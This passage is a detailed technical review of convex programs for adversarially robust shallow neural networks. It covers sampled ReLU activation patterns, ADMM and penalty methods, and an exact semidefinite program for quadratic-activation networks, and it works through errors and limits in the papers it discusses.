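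The second expression seems to have $\psi$ and $\xi$ the wrong way round. As printed, it implies that 220 patterns would reduce $\psi$ to one in a million when $n=40$ and $\xi=0.5$, but the averaging argument for 220 patterns gives only 41/221, or about 19%. Swapping the two constants makes the expression agree with standard results on sampled convex programs.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't bound the distance to the true optimum. They argue that one can apply it repeatedly, so the gap should not be too large. But a pattern that is very unlikely to be drawn can still matter a great deal. Take the inputs $0$, $0.001$ and $0.002$ with labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. A random unit with a Gaussian weight and offset switches between the outer two inputs with probability about 0.0006, so 500 draws miss every such unit 73% of the time. When they do, the network is affine on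 the three points and its mean hinge loss is at least $2/3$. With all the patterns and weak enough weight decay, the objective would be close to zero. Yet the next draw has only a 0.0006 chance of lowering the loss, which is the kind of guarantee the theorem gives.

### The test with 40 points

Bai and colleagues tested the sampling on 40 random points in the plane, without an attacker. They used the hinge loss, increased the number of patterns from 4 to 2,048 by repeated doubling, and repeated each setting 15 times. With 128 or more patterns, the loss was consistently low, and adding patterns barely reduced it.

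In the theorem, 128 patterns correspond to $\psi\xi=0.318$. Splitting this evenly gives $\psi=\xi=0.56$, so with probability at least 44%, another pattern has at most a 56% chance of helping. This guarantee is much less encouraging than the experimental results.

The leveling-off of the loss at 128 sampled patterns is less encouraging than the paper suggests. Bai and colleagues compare 128 with an upper bound of 11,239 on the number of patterns, but the exact formula gives far fewer. Forty points in the plane have at most 80 patterns without an added constant coordinate and 1,562 with one. In the first case, the loss would level off because the sample had included every pattern. In the second, 128 patterns are about 8% of the total, which would be a success for sampling. Either way, the runs with 2,048 patterns must have contained repeats or patterns that no unit produces on the clean points.

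The required sample also grows in proportion to the number of training points. For 600 points and $\psi=\xi=0.1$, it is 12,067 patterns, and the theorem gives no guarantee when $P_s$ is below $n$. Bai and colleagues satisfied the condition on a large dataset with a simpler method. They drew 39,365 random hidden units, kept them fixed, and optimised only the output weights, with a penalty on their absolute values. The trained network correctly classified 99.45% of unseen MNIST images of the digits 2 and 8. This test did not include an attacker, and adding one would bring back the search for the worst perturbation.

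They also describe how to check such a sample after training by drawing fresh hidden units, calculating the fraction that violate the dual constraint, and adding a margin for sampling error. The printed margin, $\log(1/\xi)/(2N)$ for $N$ fresh units, lacks a square root. For 1,000 units and $\xi=0.05$, it should be 0.039 instead of 0.0015, so the printed rule stops too early.

### The size of the adversarial problem

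For the CIFAR-10 test with an attacker, Bai and colleagues used 36 activation patterns and 600 images of birds and ships, each represented by 147 numbers. With two vectors per pattern, the program has $2\times36\times147=10{,}584$ variables and $2\times36\times600=43{,}200$ scalar activation constraints. The recovered network has at most 72 hidden units.

Accounting for the attacker enlarges the program more than these numbers suggest. Writing the norms in the constraints as linear inequalities takes another 10,584 variables. The loss contains a separate slope $s_k$ for each of the 600 images, and each slope has 147 entries, so the slopes contribute up to 88,200 absolute values. Bai and colleagues solved their programs on a laptop with MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver, called through the modelling packages CVX and CVXPY. With the 12,067 patterns that the theorem requires, the program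 would have about 3.5 million variables and 14.5 million activation constraints.

### How many sampled patterns survive the attacker?

In ordinary training, nearly every sampled pattern is usable, because the vector that produced it satisfies its constraints. Under the robust constraints, a pattern may permit only the zero vector. Bai and colleagues do not report how many of their patterns this affects, but a small linear program can test each one. For a pattern with sign $e_k$ at point $x_k$, solve

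$$\max_{a,b,t}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_k(a\cdot x_k+b)\ge t\;\text{ for every }k,\qquad\|a\|_1\le1 .$$

If the optimum is at least $\epsilon$, the pattern permits a unit that responds to the input. The pattern "active on every point" always passes, because the offset $b$ can be as large as needed. A sample of patterns that includes this one can match the robust loss of any linear classifier.

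When the data are points on a line, a unit can switch only in a gap of at least $2\epsilon$ between neighbours, so the number of usable patterns depends on the number of such gaps. If 100 points fall at random on an interval of length 1, the expected number of these gaps is $99(1-2\epsilon)^{100}$. This is about 36 of the 99 gaps for $\epsilon=0.005$, 13 for $\epsilon=0.01$ and fewer than 2 for $\epsilon=0.02$. With 1,000 points and $\epsilon=0.005$, the expected number is 0.04, so usually no gap is wide enough.

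Random sampling helps somewhat because random switching points are more likely to fall in wide gaps. For $\epsilon=0.01$, only 13% of the gaps are usable, but about 40% of the random switching points that fall between neighbours land in a usable one. Images may behave quite differently from points on a line. Mishkin and colleagues note that the cones become very narrow when there are many more points than dimensions, and a narrow cone is less likely to contain a vector that keeps every point at the required distance.

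Unusable patterns also undermine the sampling guarantee. Bai and colleagues extend their theorem to the adversarial program, arguing that the theorem makes no assumptions about the data. But if 99% of draws give unusable patterns, a new pattern will fail to lower the loss at least 99% of the time, even when the sample is poor. Running the linear program on each draw and keeping only the usable patterns would avoid this problem.

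### ADMM

An interior-point solver solves a new linear system at each step, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of variables. Bai and colleagues replaced this solver with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives each part of a problem its own copy of the variables and gradually forces the copies to agree. They tested ADMM only on standard training, without an attacker.

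Let $u$ be the list of all the vectors $v_i$ and $w_i$, let $F$ be the matrix that turns it into predictions, and let $G$ be the matrix that computes the left-hand sides of the activation constraints. The standard convex program becomes

$$\min_{u,v,s}\;\ell(Fu,y)+\beta\sum_i\|v_i\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad u=v,\quad Gu=s,\quad s\ge0 ,$$

where the sum now runs over all $2P_s$ vectors in $v$. One round has four steps:

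1. Update $u$ to lower the loss while keeping $u$ close to $v$ and $Gu$ close to $s$. For the squared loss, this means solving a linear system with the matrix $I+\tfrac1\rho F^\top F+G^\top G$, where $\rho$ sets how strongly the copies attract each other.
2. Update $v$ by shortening each vector by $\beta/\rho$, or setting it to zero if it is shorter than that.
3. Update $s$ by replacing negative entries with zero.
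4. Add the remaining disagreements between the copies to running totals, which correct the next round.

The matrix in step 1 never changes, so the solver factorises it only once, in cubic time. Bai and colleagues count on the order of $nP_s+d^2P_s^2$ operations for each later round, and forming $Gu$ adds another $ndP_s$. For losses without a closed-form update, they take gradient steps on one randomly chosen pattern at a time.

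This is a big saving for small samples. For the 784-pixel images of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing, 18 patterns give a matrix with 28,224 rows that takes up about 6.4 gigabytes. With 12,000 patterns, as many as there are training images, the matrix would take up almost 3 million gigabytes. The quadratic scaling in the paper's title is therefore impractical on image data at the sample size the paper's theorem requires.

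Bai and colleagues trained networks to tell pullovers from bags, with 30 rounds of ADMM and the squared loss, and averaged five runs:

| Pixels per image | Method | Training loss | CPU time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | Back-propagation | 540.0 | 74.09 |
| 784 | ADMM | 119.0 | 423.5 |
| 196 | Back-propagation | 677.1 | 25.03 |
| 196 | ADMM | 420.1 | 11.45 |

ADMM reached a lower loss than back-propagation at both sizes, but it was faster only on the smaller images, where the matrix has a sixteenth as many entries. All four test accuracies were between 98.1% and 98.5%. The 74.09 seconds for back-propagation also appears in the paper's MNIST results, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

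The table doesn't show how close ADMM came to the optimum, because Bai and colleagues give no interior-point result for Fashion-MNIST. They do give one for MNIST, where ten rounds of ADMM took 802 seconds and reached a loss of 223.2, while the interior-point solver took 14,879 seconds and reached 1.146. However, the interior-point solver's network did much worse on unseen digits. ADMM is guaranteed to converge to the global optimum if it keeps running, but these runs stopped far short of it.

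The proof that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round assumes a sufficiently small step size in step 4 and a strictly convex loss whose gradient exists everywhere and changes at a limited rate. Squared loss and cross-entropy meet the conditions on the loss, but hinge loss doesn't. The proof doesn't cover the robust versions of any of the three, because they contain the norm $\|s_k\|_1$, which isn't differentiable everywhere. An adversarial version of ADMM would also need further copies for the slopes $s_k$ and for the norms in the activation constraints.

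Later work has adapted ADMM to graphics processors. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses CRONOS, a specialised version of ADMM that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, to train a convex network on top of a pre-trained language model. According to the paper, CRONOS eases the memory limits that arise in classification with such models. The paper addresses learning from human preferences and does not use an adversarial perturbation set.

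### Replacing the constraints with a penalty

Another option is to move the constraints into the objective and use standard deep learning tools. Ergen and Pilanci did this for non-adversarial training of three-layer networks in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021), using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Kuelbs and colleagues applied the idea to the convex adversarial program. Theirs is the only one of these scalable methods whose developers tested it against adversarial attacks.

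To the robust hinge loss and the weight decay, they add the term

$$\tau\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{P_s}\Bigl(\epsilon\bigl(\|v_i\|_*+\|w_i\|_*\bigr)-e_{ik}\,x_k\cdot(v_i+w_i)\Bigr)_+ ,$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty and $e_{ik}$ is $+1$ if pattern $i$ is active on $x_k$ and $-1$ otherwise. They start with all weights at zero and minimise the sum with Adam, a standard variant of stochastic gradient descent. With 500 patterns and all the CIFAR-10 training images, the penalty stands in for 50 million scalar constraints per output, over a thousand times as many as in Bai and colleagues' test. The inputs were features from a pre-trained image network instead of raw pixels.

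The formula is flawed because it adds the violations of $v_i$ and $w_i$ before taking the positive part. If $w_i$ satisfies its constraint with slack, $v_i$ can violate its own constraint without penalty, and vice versa.

The earlier example with the points $-2$, $0$ and $2$, labels $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, and $\epsilon=0.5$ shows how serious this problem can be. For the pattern "active on 2", let $v=(1,0)$ and $w=(0,-0.5)$. At $x=0$, $v$ violates its constraint by 0.5, and $w$ has exactly 0.5 of slack. At $x=2$, $w$ violates its constraint, and $v$ has more than enough slack to offset the violation. The penalty is zero at all three points. If we add the mirror image for the pattern "active on −2" and the vector $w=(0,1)$ for "active on all three", the formula for the robust hinge loss also gives zero, and the weight decay is $4\beta$.

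In the actual network, the units with weights $(0,-0.5)$ never switch on, although the formula counts them as raising the output by 0.5 at the outer points. The network therefore computes $|x|-1$, the solution of ordinary training, and the attacker can cut each of its margins to 0.5. The true robust optimum has an objective value of about $5.47\beta$ for $\beta\le0.1$, and no solution that satisfies all the constraints can have a lower one. The minimum of the penalised objective is at most $4\beta$, so its minimiser must break the constraints, however large $\tau$ is.

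The repair is to give $v_i$ and $w_i$ separate positive parts:

$$\bigl(\epsilon\|v_i\|_*-e_{ik}\,x_k\cdot v_i\bigr)_+ +\bigl(\epsilon\|w_i\|_*-e_{ik}\,x_k\cdot w_i\bigr)_+ .$$

This is still convex and takes about as much computation. If Kuelbs and colleagues' code follows the printed formula, their training objective may understate the true robust loss. Attacks on the trained network still measure its robustness, because they do not rely on the penalty.

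Kuelbs and colleagues write that violations "remain negligible throughout training" when the weights start at zero, but they give no measurements. Zero weights satisfy every constraint with equality, so the first step can violate some of them. Measuring the largest violation for each vector would show whether the violations stay negligible.

### Dropping the constraints and repairing the solution

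Mishkin and colleagues avoid the constraints for most of the computation by using a gated ReLU network, in which a fixed pattern determines where each unit is active, regardless of its weights. Training this network is a group Lasso problem with one unconstrained vector $u_i$ per pattern. They solve it with FISTA, an accelerated gradient method that comes within $\eta$ of the optimum in a number of steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{\eta}$, compared with $1/\eta^2$ for simple subgradient methods.

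To get an ordinary ReLU network, they then split each vector into $u_i=v_i-w_i$, with both parts satisfying the activation constraints. The predictions stay the same, but the weights get larger. With suitable patterns, the optimum $p^\star$ of the full ReLU program and the optimum $d^\star$ of the gated problem satisfy

$$d^\star\le p^\star\le d^\star+2\beta\kappa\sum_i\|u_i\|_2 .$$

$\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of a matrix made from some of the training points, and it measures how narrow the cones are. Unlike the sampling theorem, this result bounds the distance to the true optimum, but the bound can be loose when $\kappa$ is large. The method and a related solver for the constrained program scaled to MNIST and CIFAR-10, again without an attacker.

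In theory, the splitting step also works for the adversarial program. If a pattern permits a vector $c$ that strictly satisfies every robust constraint, then for large enough $t$ the vectors $v_i=u_i+tc$ and $w_i=tc$ both satisfy the constraints. Their difference is still $u_i$, and the robust loss depends only on these differences, so the split leaves it unchanged. One could therefore discard the patterns that permit no such $c$, minimise the robust loss without activation constraints, and split the result at the end. The split again makes the weights larger. When the data allow only a small margin in the constraints, $t$ has to be large, and the network contains pairs of steep units whose outputs cancel inside the boxes but may not cancel between them, where test inputs can fall.

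## Quadratic activations and an exact convex program

The ReLU program needs activation patterns because every hidden unit has a kink, and it needs its restriction because an attacker can push an input across a kink. Quadratic activations have no kinks. With them, the network's output is a single quadratic function of the input, and the worst perturbation in a Euclidean ball has an exact convex description. Kuelbs and colleagues used this to derive a convex program with the same optimal value as the adversarial training problem. However, the network can represent far fewer functions than a ReLU network, and the program is not exact for max-norm attacks.

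### A network that is one quadratic function

Bartan and Pilanci (2021), in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, had already found a convex program for training such networks without an attacker. They use the activation

$$\sigma(t)=at^2+bt+c,\qquad a=0.09,\;b=0.5,\;c=0.47 ,$$

which approximates the ReLU. Up to rounding, these coefficients are the least-squares fit on the interval from $-5$ to $5$. The fit is rough even there, since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.47 instead of 0, and outside the interval it soon fails. At $t=-10$ the ReLU gives 0 and the quadratic gives 4.47. Polynomial activations also have a use of their own in computing on encrypted data, where additions and multiplications are the only easy operations.

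Putting this activation into a network with $m$ hidden units and collecting terms gives

$$f(x)=a\,x^\top\Bigl(\sum_j\alpha_j u_ju_j^\top\Bigr)x+b\Bigl(\sum_j\alpha_j u_j\Bigr)\cdot x+c\sum_j\alpha_j .$$

The weights affect the output only through three sums (a matrix, a vector and a number), and the output is linear in all three. Training is still non-convex in the original weights, but one can try to optimise over the sums directly.

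### Choosing a penalty

Whether this works depends on the penalty. Bartan and Pilanci fix every hidden weight vector at length one and penalise the absolute values of the output weights:

$$\min_{u,\alpha}\;\ell\bigl(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n);\,y\bigr)+\beta\sum_{j=1}^m|\alpha_j|\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\|u_j\|_2=1 .$$

For ReLU units, weight decay amounts to the same kind of penalty after rescaling. For the pure square activation $t^2$ it does not, because doubling the hidden weights quadruples the output. After the best rescaling, the penalty on a unit is proportional to $|\alpha|^{2/3}$, where $\alpha$ is its output weight when its hidden weights have length one. One unit with $\alpha=8$ is therefore penalized half as much as eight units with $\alpha=1$. The penalty is lower when the output is concentrated in few units, and finding the best way to do that is a hard combinatorial problem.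 Bartan and Pilanci prove that training with the square activation and weight decay is NP-hard at any width as $\beta$ approaches zero. Cubing the norms instead of squaring them makes the penalty proportional to $|\alpha|$ and the problem tractable again.

### From hidden units to two matrices

Take the units with positive output weights, append a 1 to each hidden weight vector, and form

$$Z=\sum_{\alpha_j>0}\alpha_j\begin{pmatrix}u_j\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_j\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}=\begin{pmatrix}Z_1&Z_2\\Z_2^\top&Z_4\end{pmatrix}.$$

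The blocks contain the three sums for these units. Let $Z'$ be the same matrix for the units with negative output weights, using $|\alpha_j|$, and let $\tilde Z=Z-Z'$. The output is then

$$f(x)=a\,x^\top\tilde Z_1x+b\,\tilde Z_2\cdot x+c\,\tilde Z_4 ,$$

and the penalty is $\beta(Z_4+Z_4')$. Neither matrix has a negative eigenvalue, which one writes as $Z\succeq0$ and $Z'\succeq0$. Since the hidden weight vectors have length one, the trace of $Z_1$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) equals $Z_4$, and likewise for $Z'$. Bartan and Pilanci's semidefinite program (SDP) minimises the loss plus this penalty over all pairs of matrices that meet these conditions.

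The SDP would be only a relaxation if some of these matrices did not come from a network. But every one of them does, and a procedure that Bartan and Pilanci call neural decomposition finds the units:

1. Write $Z$ as a sum of matrices $pp^\top$, for example by scaling each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue.
2. Split each $p$ into its first $d$ entries $q$ and its last entry $e$, and compute the imbalance $\|q\|_2^2-e^2$. The imbalances add up to $\operatorname{tr}Z_1-Z_4=0$.
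3. If $p_1$ has a nonzero imbalance, pick a $p_2$ whose imbalance has the opposite sign. Replace the two by $(p_1+sp_2)/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ and $(p_2-sp_1)/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. This leaves the sum unchanged for every $s$, and solving a quadratic equation gives an $s$ for which the first new vector is balanced.
4. Set the balanced vector aside and repeat with the rest.

A balanced vector $(q,e)$, with its sign chosen so that $e>0$, gives a hidden unit with weights $q/e$ and output weight $e^2$, or $-e^2$ if the vector came from $Z'$.

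For example, with one input, the $2\times2$ identity matrix meets the conditions. Its eigenvectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have imbalances of $1$ and $-1$, so neither is a valid unit. Step 3 with $s=1$ turns them into $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. These give two hidden units with input weights $1$ and $-1$, each with an output weight of $\tfrac12$. Together the units compute $0.09x^2+0.47$, the function that the identity matrix represents.

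The procedure produces as many units as the rank of the matrix. The SDP therefore has the same optimal value as the original problem whenever the network has at least $m^*=\operatorname{rank}Z^*+\operatorname{rank}Z'^*$ hidden units, where the stars mark an optimal solution. This number is at most $2(d+1)$, regardless of the number of training points, and stronger regularisation tends to lower it. On a credit approval dataset with 15 features, where the bound is 32, Bartan and Pilanci got their best test accuracy with about 20 units.

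They also compared the SDP with SGD on 100 artificial data points with ten features, labelled by a network with ten hidden units. Some SGD runs got stuck in local minima even with a tuned learning rate, and the SDP took much less time to reach the global optimum.

### The worst perturbation in a ball

Now let the attacker move each training point by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$. Write $w_k$ for the worst margin at $x_k$, which is a single number here and not one of the weight vectors of the ReLU program:

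$$w_k=\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le r}y_kf(x_k+\delta).$$

The function being minimised is itself a quadratic, $\delta^\top Q_k\delta+g_k\cdot\delta+h_k$, with

$$Q_k=y_ka\tilde Z_1,\qquad g_k=y_k\bigl(2a\tilde Z_1x_k+b\tilde Z_2\bigr),\qquad h_k=y_kf(x_k).$$

It can curve downwards in some directions, so descending from the clean input may end at a local minimum. The S-procedure, a classical result about pairs of quadratic functions, avoids the search. It states that a number $w$ is at most the worst margin exactly when some multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies

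$$\delta^\top Q_k\delta+g_k\cdot\delta+h_k-w+\lambda\bigl(\|\delta\|_2^2-r^2\bigr)\ge0\quad\text{for every }\delta ,$$

including perturbations outside the ball. A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix of coefficients has no negative eigenvalues, so this is the same as

$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda I+Q_k&\tfrac12g_k\\\tfrac12g_k^\top&h_k-\lambda r^2-w\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

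One direction is easy to prove. Inside the ball, the term with $\lambda$ is zero or negative, so the rest must be non-negative and the margin is at least $w$.

The converse uses a relaxation that allows weighted averages of perturbations. The attacker chooses a matrix $P\succeq0$ with a corner entry of 1 and an upper-left block whose trace is at most $r^2$. A single perturbation $\delta$ corresponds to $P=(\delta,1)(\delta,1)^\top$. The rotation from neural decomposition splits any allowed $P$ into pieces $(q,e)(q,e)^\top$ with $\|q\|_2\le re$. Each piece is a permitted perturbation $q/e$ with weight $e^2$, and the weights add up to 1. The value of $P$ is therefore an average of margins at permitted perturbations, and at least one of those margins is as low as the average. So the relaxation has the same worst-case margin as the original problem, and its dual is the matrix condition.

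As an example, take the margin $-t^2+t+3$ for a single perturbation $t$ with $|t|\le1$. The function is concave, so its minimum lies at an endpoint. The values there are 3 at $t=1$ and 1 at $t=-1$, so the worst margin is 1. The matrix condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda-1&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&3-\lambda-w\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 ,$$

which for $\lambda>1$ means that $w\le3-\lambda-\frac{1}{4(\lambda-1)}$. The right-hand side is largest at $\lambda=1.5$, where it equals $3-1.5-0.5=1$. With these values the S-procedure's inequality reads $\tfrac12(t+1)^2\ge0$. The left-hand side is zero at $t=-1$, the worst perturbation.

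### The exact adversarial program

In the matrix condition, $Q_k$, $g_k$ and $h_k$ are linear in $Z$ and $Z'$, and $\lambda$ and $w$ enter linearly too. One can therefore add one such condition per training point to Bartan and Pilanci's program and keep it convex. With the hinge loss, Kuelbs and colleagues' program is

$$\min_{Z,Z',\lambda,w}\;\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n(1-w_k)_+ +\beta\,(Z_4+Z_4')$$

subject to

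$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_kI+y_ka\tilde Z_1&y_k\bigl(a\tilde Z_1x_k+\tfrac b2\tilde Z_2\bigr)\\[2pt]y_k\bigl(a\tilde Z_1x_k+\tfrac b2\tilde Z_2\bigr)^{\!\top}&y_kf(x_k)-\lambda_kr^2-w_k\end{pmatrix}\succeq0,\quad\lambda_k\ge0\quad\text{for every }k,$$

$$Z\succeq0,\quad Z'\succeq0,\quad\operatorname{tr}Z_1=Z_4,\quad\operatorname{tr}Z_1'=Z_4' .$$

The corner entry must contain $-w_k$. Two displayed equations in the paper's proof have a plus sign there, although the later steps have the correct sign. With the plus sign, the condition puts no upper limit on $w_k$. The solver could then set every weight to zero and every $w_k$ to 1, and report a perfect loss for a network that outputs zero everywhere.

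The conditions only require $w_k$ to be at most the worst margin. This is enough because the hinge loss never increases with $w_k$, so raising $w_k$ to the worst margin can't worsen the objective.

Kuelbs and colleagues prove that the program and the original adversarial training problem have the same optimal value if the network has at least $\operatorname{rank}Z^*+\operatorname{rank}Z'^*$ hidden units. They use Lagrangian duality for one half of the proof, but a direct argument also works. Any network gives a pair $Z,Z'$, and the S-procedure gives the multipliers, so the network corresponds to a feasible point of the program with the same objective. In the other direction, neural decomposition turns an optimal pair $Z^*,Z'^*$ into a network that computes the same function everywhere with the same penalty, so its worst-case margins match those in the program. With fewer hidden units, the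 program still gives a lower bound on the objective the network can achieve.

The theorem covers convex losses that never increase with the margin, including hinge loss and cross-entropy. Kuelbs and colleagues leave regression to future work. The squared loss would need two matrix conditions per training point, because the attacker can push the prediction too high or too low.

### The missing offset and the nine points

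The formulas in both papers give the hidden units no bias term, which limits the functions the network can compute. Since $\operatorname{tr}\tilde Z_1=\tilde Z_4$, the constant term of $f$ always equals $c/a\approx5.22$ times the sum of the coefficients of the squared inputs. For example, with one input, the network can compute $0.09x^2+0.47$ but not $x^2-1$.

Because of this, the network cannot correctly classify the nine points from the discussion of the ReLU program, eight positive ones around the unit circle and a negative one at its centre, even without an attacker. If $T$ is the sum of the two squared-term coefficients, the average output on the circle is $T/2+5.22T$ and the output at the centre is $5.22T$. Both are positive multiples of $T$, so they cannot have the opposite signs that correct classification requires.

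Appending a constant coordinate to each input solves the problem, because the network can then represent every quadratic function. The attacker may not change the constant, so the upper-left block of the matrix condition keeps only the coordinates that can move. At an attack radius of 0.4, where the ReLU program finds nothing better than a constant classifier, the function

$$f(x)=10\|x\|_2^2-2.6$$

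has a robust hinge loss of zero. Its output is at least 1 wherever the attacker can move a circle point and at most $-1$ wherever the attacker can move the centre. Five hidden units are enough to build this function, with output weights whose absolute values add up to about 323. At $\beta=10^{-4}$ the optimum of the SDP is therefore at most 0.032. A function of the same form works for every radius below 0.5, the point at which no classifier can succeed. The data suit a quadratic, of course, since the right boundary is a circle.

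### Distance to the decision boundary

The S-procedure also gives the exact Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary, the set of points where $f$ is zero. Take an input $x$ that the network classifies correctly with label $y$. Any point with $yf\le0$ lies on or beyond the boundary, so the nearest such point lies on it. The squared distance is therefore the largest number $s$ for which $\|x-z\|_2^2\ge s$ whenever $yf(z)\le0$. If the network can output both signs, this holds exactly when some $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies

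$$\begin{pmatrix}I+\lambda ya\tilde Z_1&-x+\tfrac12\lambda yb\tilde Z_2\\[2pt]\bigl(-x+\tfrac12\lambda yb\tilde Z_2\bigr)^{\!\top}&\|x\|_2^2-s+\lambda yc\tilde Z_4\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The network is already trained, so $s$ and $\lambda$ are the only variables. For the margin $-t^2+t+3$ and an input at $t=0$, the largest $s$ is about 1.697, which corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{s}\approx1.303$. This matches the distance from the input to the nearer root of the quadratic, $(1-\sqrt{13})/2\approx-1.303$.

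The exact distance calculation works for test inputs as well as training inputs. The robust accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that lie more than $r$ from the decision boundary. Because the calculation is exact, no attack within that radius can lower this accuracy. For ReLU networks, the convex program gives this guarantee only at the training points.

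### Why the method needs a ball

A single quadratic inequality defines a Euclidean ball, but a max-norm box needs one per coordinate, $\delta_i^2\le\epsilon^2$. The rotation can balance only one of these at a time. Bartan and Pilanci note that such relaxations are generally inexact with several quadratic constraints, and they give maximum cut as the standard example.

Maximum cut also shows that an exact, fast replacement is unlikely. Replacing each $|x_i-x_j|$ in the earlier maximum cut network with its square makes the output the sum of $(x_i-x_j)^2$ over all links. A quadratic network can compute this sum up to an added constant, and the sum's maximum when every $x_i$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ is four times the size of the largest cut. Finding the worst max-norm perturbation for a quadratic network is therefore NP-hard, as it is for ReLU networks.

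One can still give each coordinate its own multiplier in the matrix condition. The resulting $w_k$ may be below the true worst margin but never above it, so the program would give an upper bound, as the ReLU program does. One can also enclose the box in a ball of radius $\epsilon\sqrt d$, which also protects against many perturbations that the max-norm attacker can't make.

### Tests on two small datasets

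Kuelbs and colleagues tested the program on two binary classification problems, Wisconsin Breast Cancer (benign or malignant tumours) and Ionosphere (good or bad radar returns). They used 80% of each dataset for training and said they set aside 10% each for validation and testing. They chose $\beta$ and $r$ by a parameter search and solved the SDP with SCS, an open-source solver, to a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. The baseline was Bartan and Pilanci's convex program without an attacker, with the same $\beta$.

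Although they trained against Euclidean balls, they tested with max-norm FGSM. A max-norm perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can have a Euclidean length of $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so the training ball contains the whole box only for fairly small attacks:

| Dataset | Features | $\beta$ | Training radius $r$ | Largest max-norm attack inside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Breast Cancer | 9 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
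| Ionosphere | 33 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.25 |

The adversarially trained network had higher accuracy than the baseline at every attack size on both datasets. On the breast cancer data with an attack size of 0.9, it classified 76% of test cases correctly, compared with 15% for the baseline. An attack of that size can be 2.7 long, nearly twice the training radius, so the benefit extended well beyond the perturbations used in training. But about 65% of the cases in this dataset are benign, so a classifier that always predicted benign would score about 65% under any attack.

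The test sets are small. The ionosphere accuracies are multiples of 1/71, so the test set probably had 71 cases, or about 20% of the data instead of the stated 10%. Sampling error of a few percentage points matters little for a gap of 61 points but could matter for smaller ones.

FGSM is also a weak attack on a quadratic network. Suppose the margin near an input is

$$3+0.1\,\delta_1+0.1\,\delta_2+4\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

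and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1. The gradient at the clean input is $(0.1,0.1)$, so FGSM moves to $(-1,-1)$ and raises the margin to 6.8. The perturbation $(1,-1)$ would have lowered it to $-1$. The reported accuracies are therefore upper bounds on the true robust accuracy of both networks, and the two bounds need not be equally loose.

In the tests, a quadratic network trained against an attacker withstands FGSM better than one trained without an attacker. Neither network was trained with PGD, so the tests do not show whether the global optimum of the convex program is better than what PGD training would find for the same network.

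### Choosing the radius

Kuelbs and colleagues found that robust accuracy rises fairly smoothly with the training radius $r$ and then stops improving. An earlier version of their paper suggests searching for $r$ between the minimum and the mean distance separating points with different labels in a sample of the training data.

Even the lower of these values is large. Two balls of radius $r$ overlap when their centres are less than $2r$ apart, so at a radius equal to the minimum distance, the balls around the closest pair of oppositely labelled points already overlap, and no network can have zero robust loss. A few such overlaps may be acceptable if most points gain from the wider margin. As $r$ grows further, more balls from the two classes overlap, until only a network whose output hardly varies can avoid large losses, and such a network can't tell the classes apart. Solving the program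 exactly doesn't help, because the fault is in the choice of $r$.

### Cost and expressive power

The SDP has no activation patterns, so its size grows polynomially with the number of input features and training points. For 100 points with ten features, the exact ReLU program can involve trillions of patterns, while the adversarial SDP has 102 matrices with 11 rows each.

But the attacker makes the SDP take much more computation to solve. Each training point now adds a matrix constraint with $d+1$ rows, whereas the SDP without an attacker has only two matrix constraints and a linear equation for each training point. For the ionosphere data, with about 280 training points, that gives about 280 matrices with 34 rows. All of MNIST would require 60,000 matrices with 785 rows, or about 18.5 billion distinct entries. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Kuelbs and colleagues trained the quadratic network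 on only a small random sample of the data.

The worst margins can also be found without the matrix constraints. All the $Q_k$ are multiples of the same matrix $\tilde Z_1$, so after a single eigenvalue decomposition, each training point's problem needs only a search over one number, $\lambda_k$. The worst margin is a minimum of linear functions of $Z$ and $Z'$, so it is concave in them. A subgradient method could therefore compute exact attacks on each mini-batch and still approach the global optimum, without storing the $n$ matrix constraints.

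The limit on what the network can represent can't be fixed this way. Its decision boundary is the zero set of one quadratic function. In the plane, this is a conic section such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, or one or two straight lines. A quadratic changes sign at most twice along a line, so a quadratic network of any width can't fit four points on a line whose labels alternate. A ReLU network can fit them with a few units. Hidden units beyond the first $2(d+1)$ add nothing to what a quadratic network can represent, while each extra ReLU unit can add another bend to the network's function.

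On three small datasets, Bartan and Pilanci found that quadratic networks trained with their SDP had accuracy competitive with ReLU networks trained by back-propagation. They also cite work on deep networks in which a quadratic activation reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96% for ReLU, and 76% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81% for ReLU. Those results depend on stacking layers, each of which doubles the degree of the polynomial. The exact adversarial program covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose output is a polynomial of degree two.

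## Other convex routes to robust shallow networks

The convex adversarial program computes the robust loss exactly, but it excludes every ReLU network whose units switch near a training point. An older approach allows all ReLU networks and replaces the robust loss with an upper bound that is easier to compute. Two newer approaches use convex training but change what the network should withstand. One limits how steep the network can be anywhere, and the other guards against errors in the training data as a whole.

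### Bounding what the attacker can gain

As an attacker moves an input, the network's slope is always the sum of $\alpha_ju_j$ over the active units. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, bound the size of this slope over all combinations of active units, including those that no nearby input produces. A max-norm attacker can then lower the margin by at most $\epsilon G$, where

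$$G=\max_{s\in[0,1]^m}\Bigl\|\sum_{j=1}^m s_j\alpha_ju_j\Bigr\|_1 .$$

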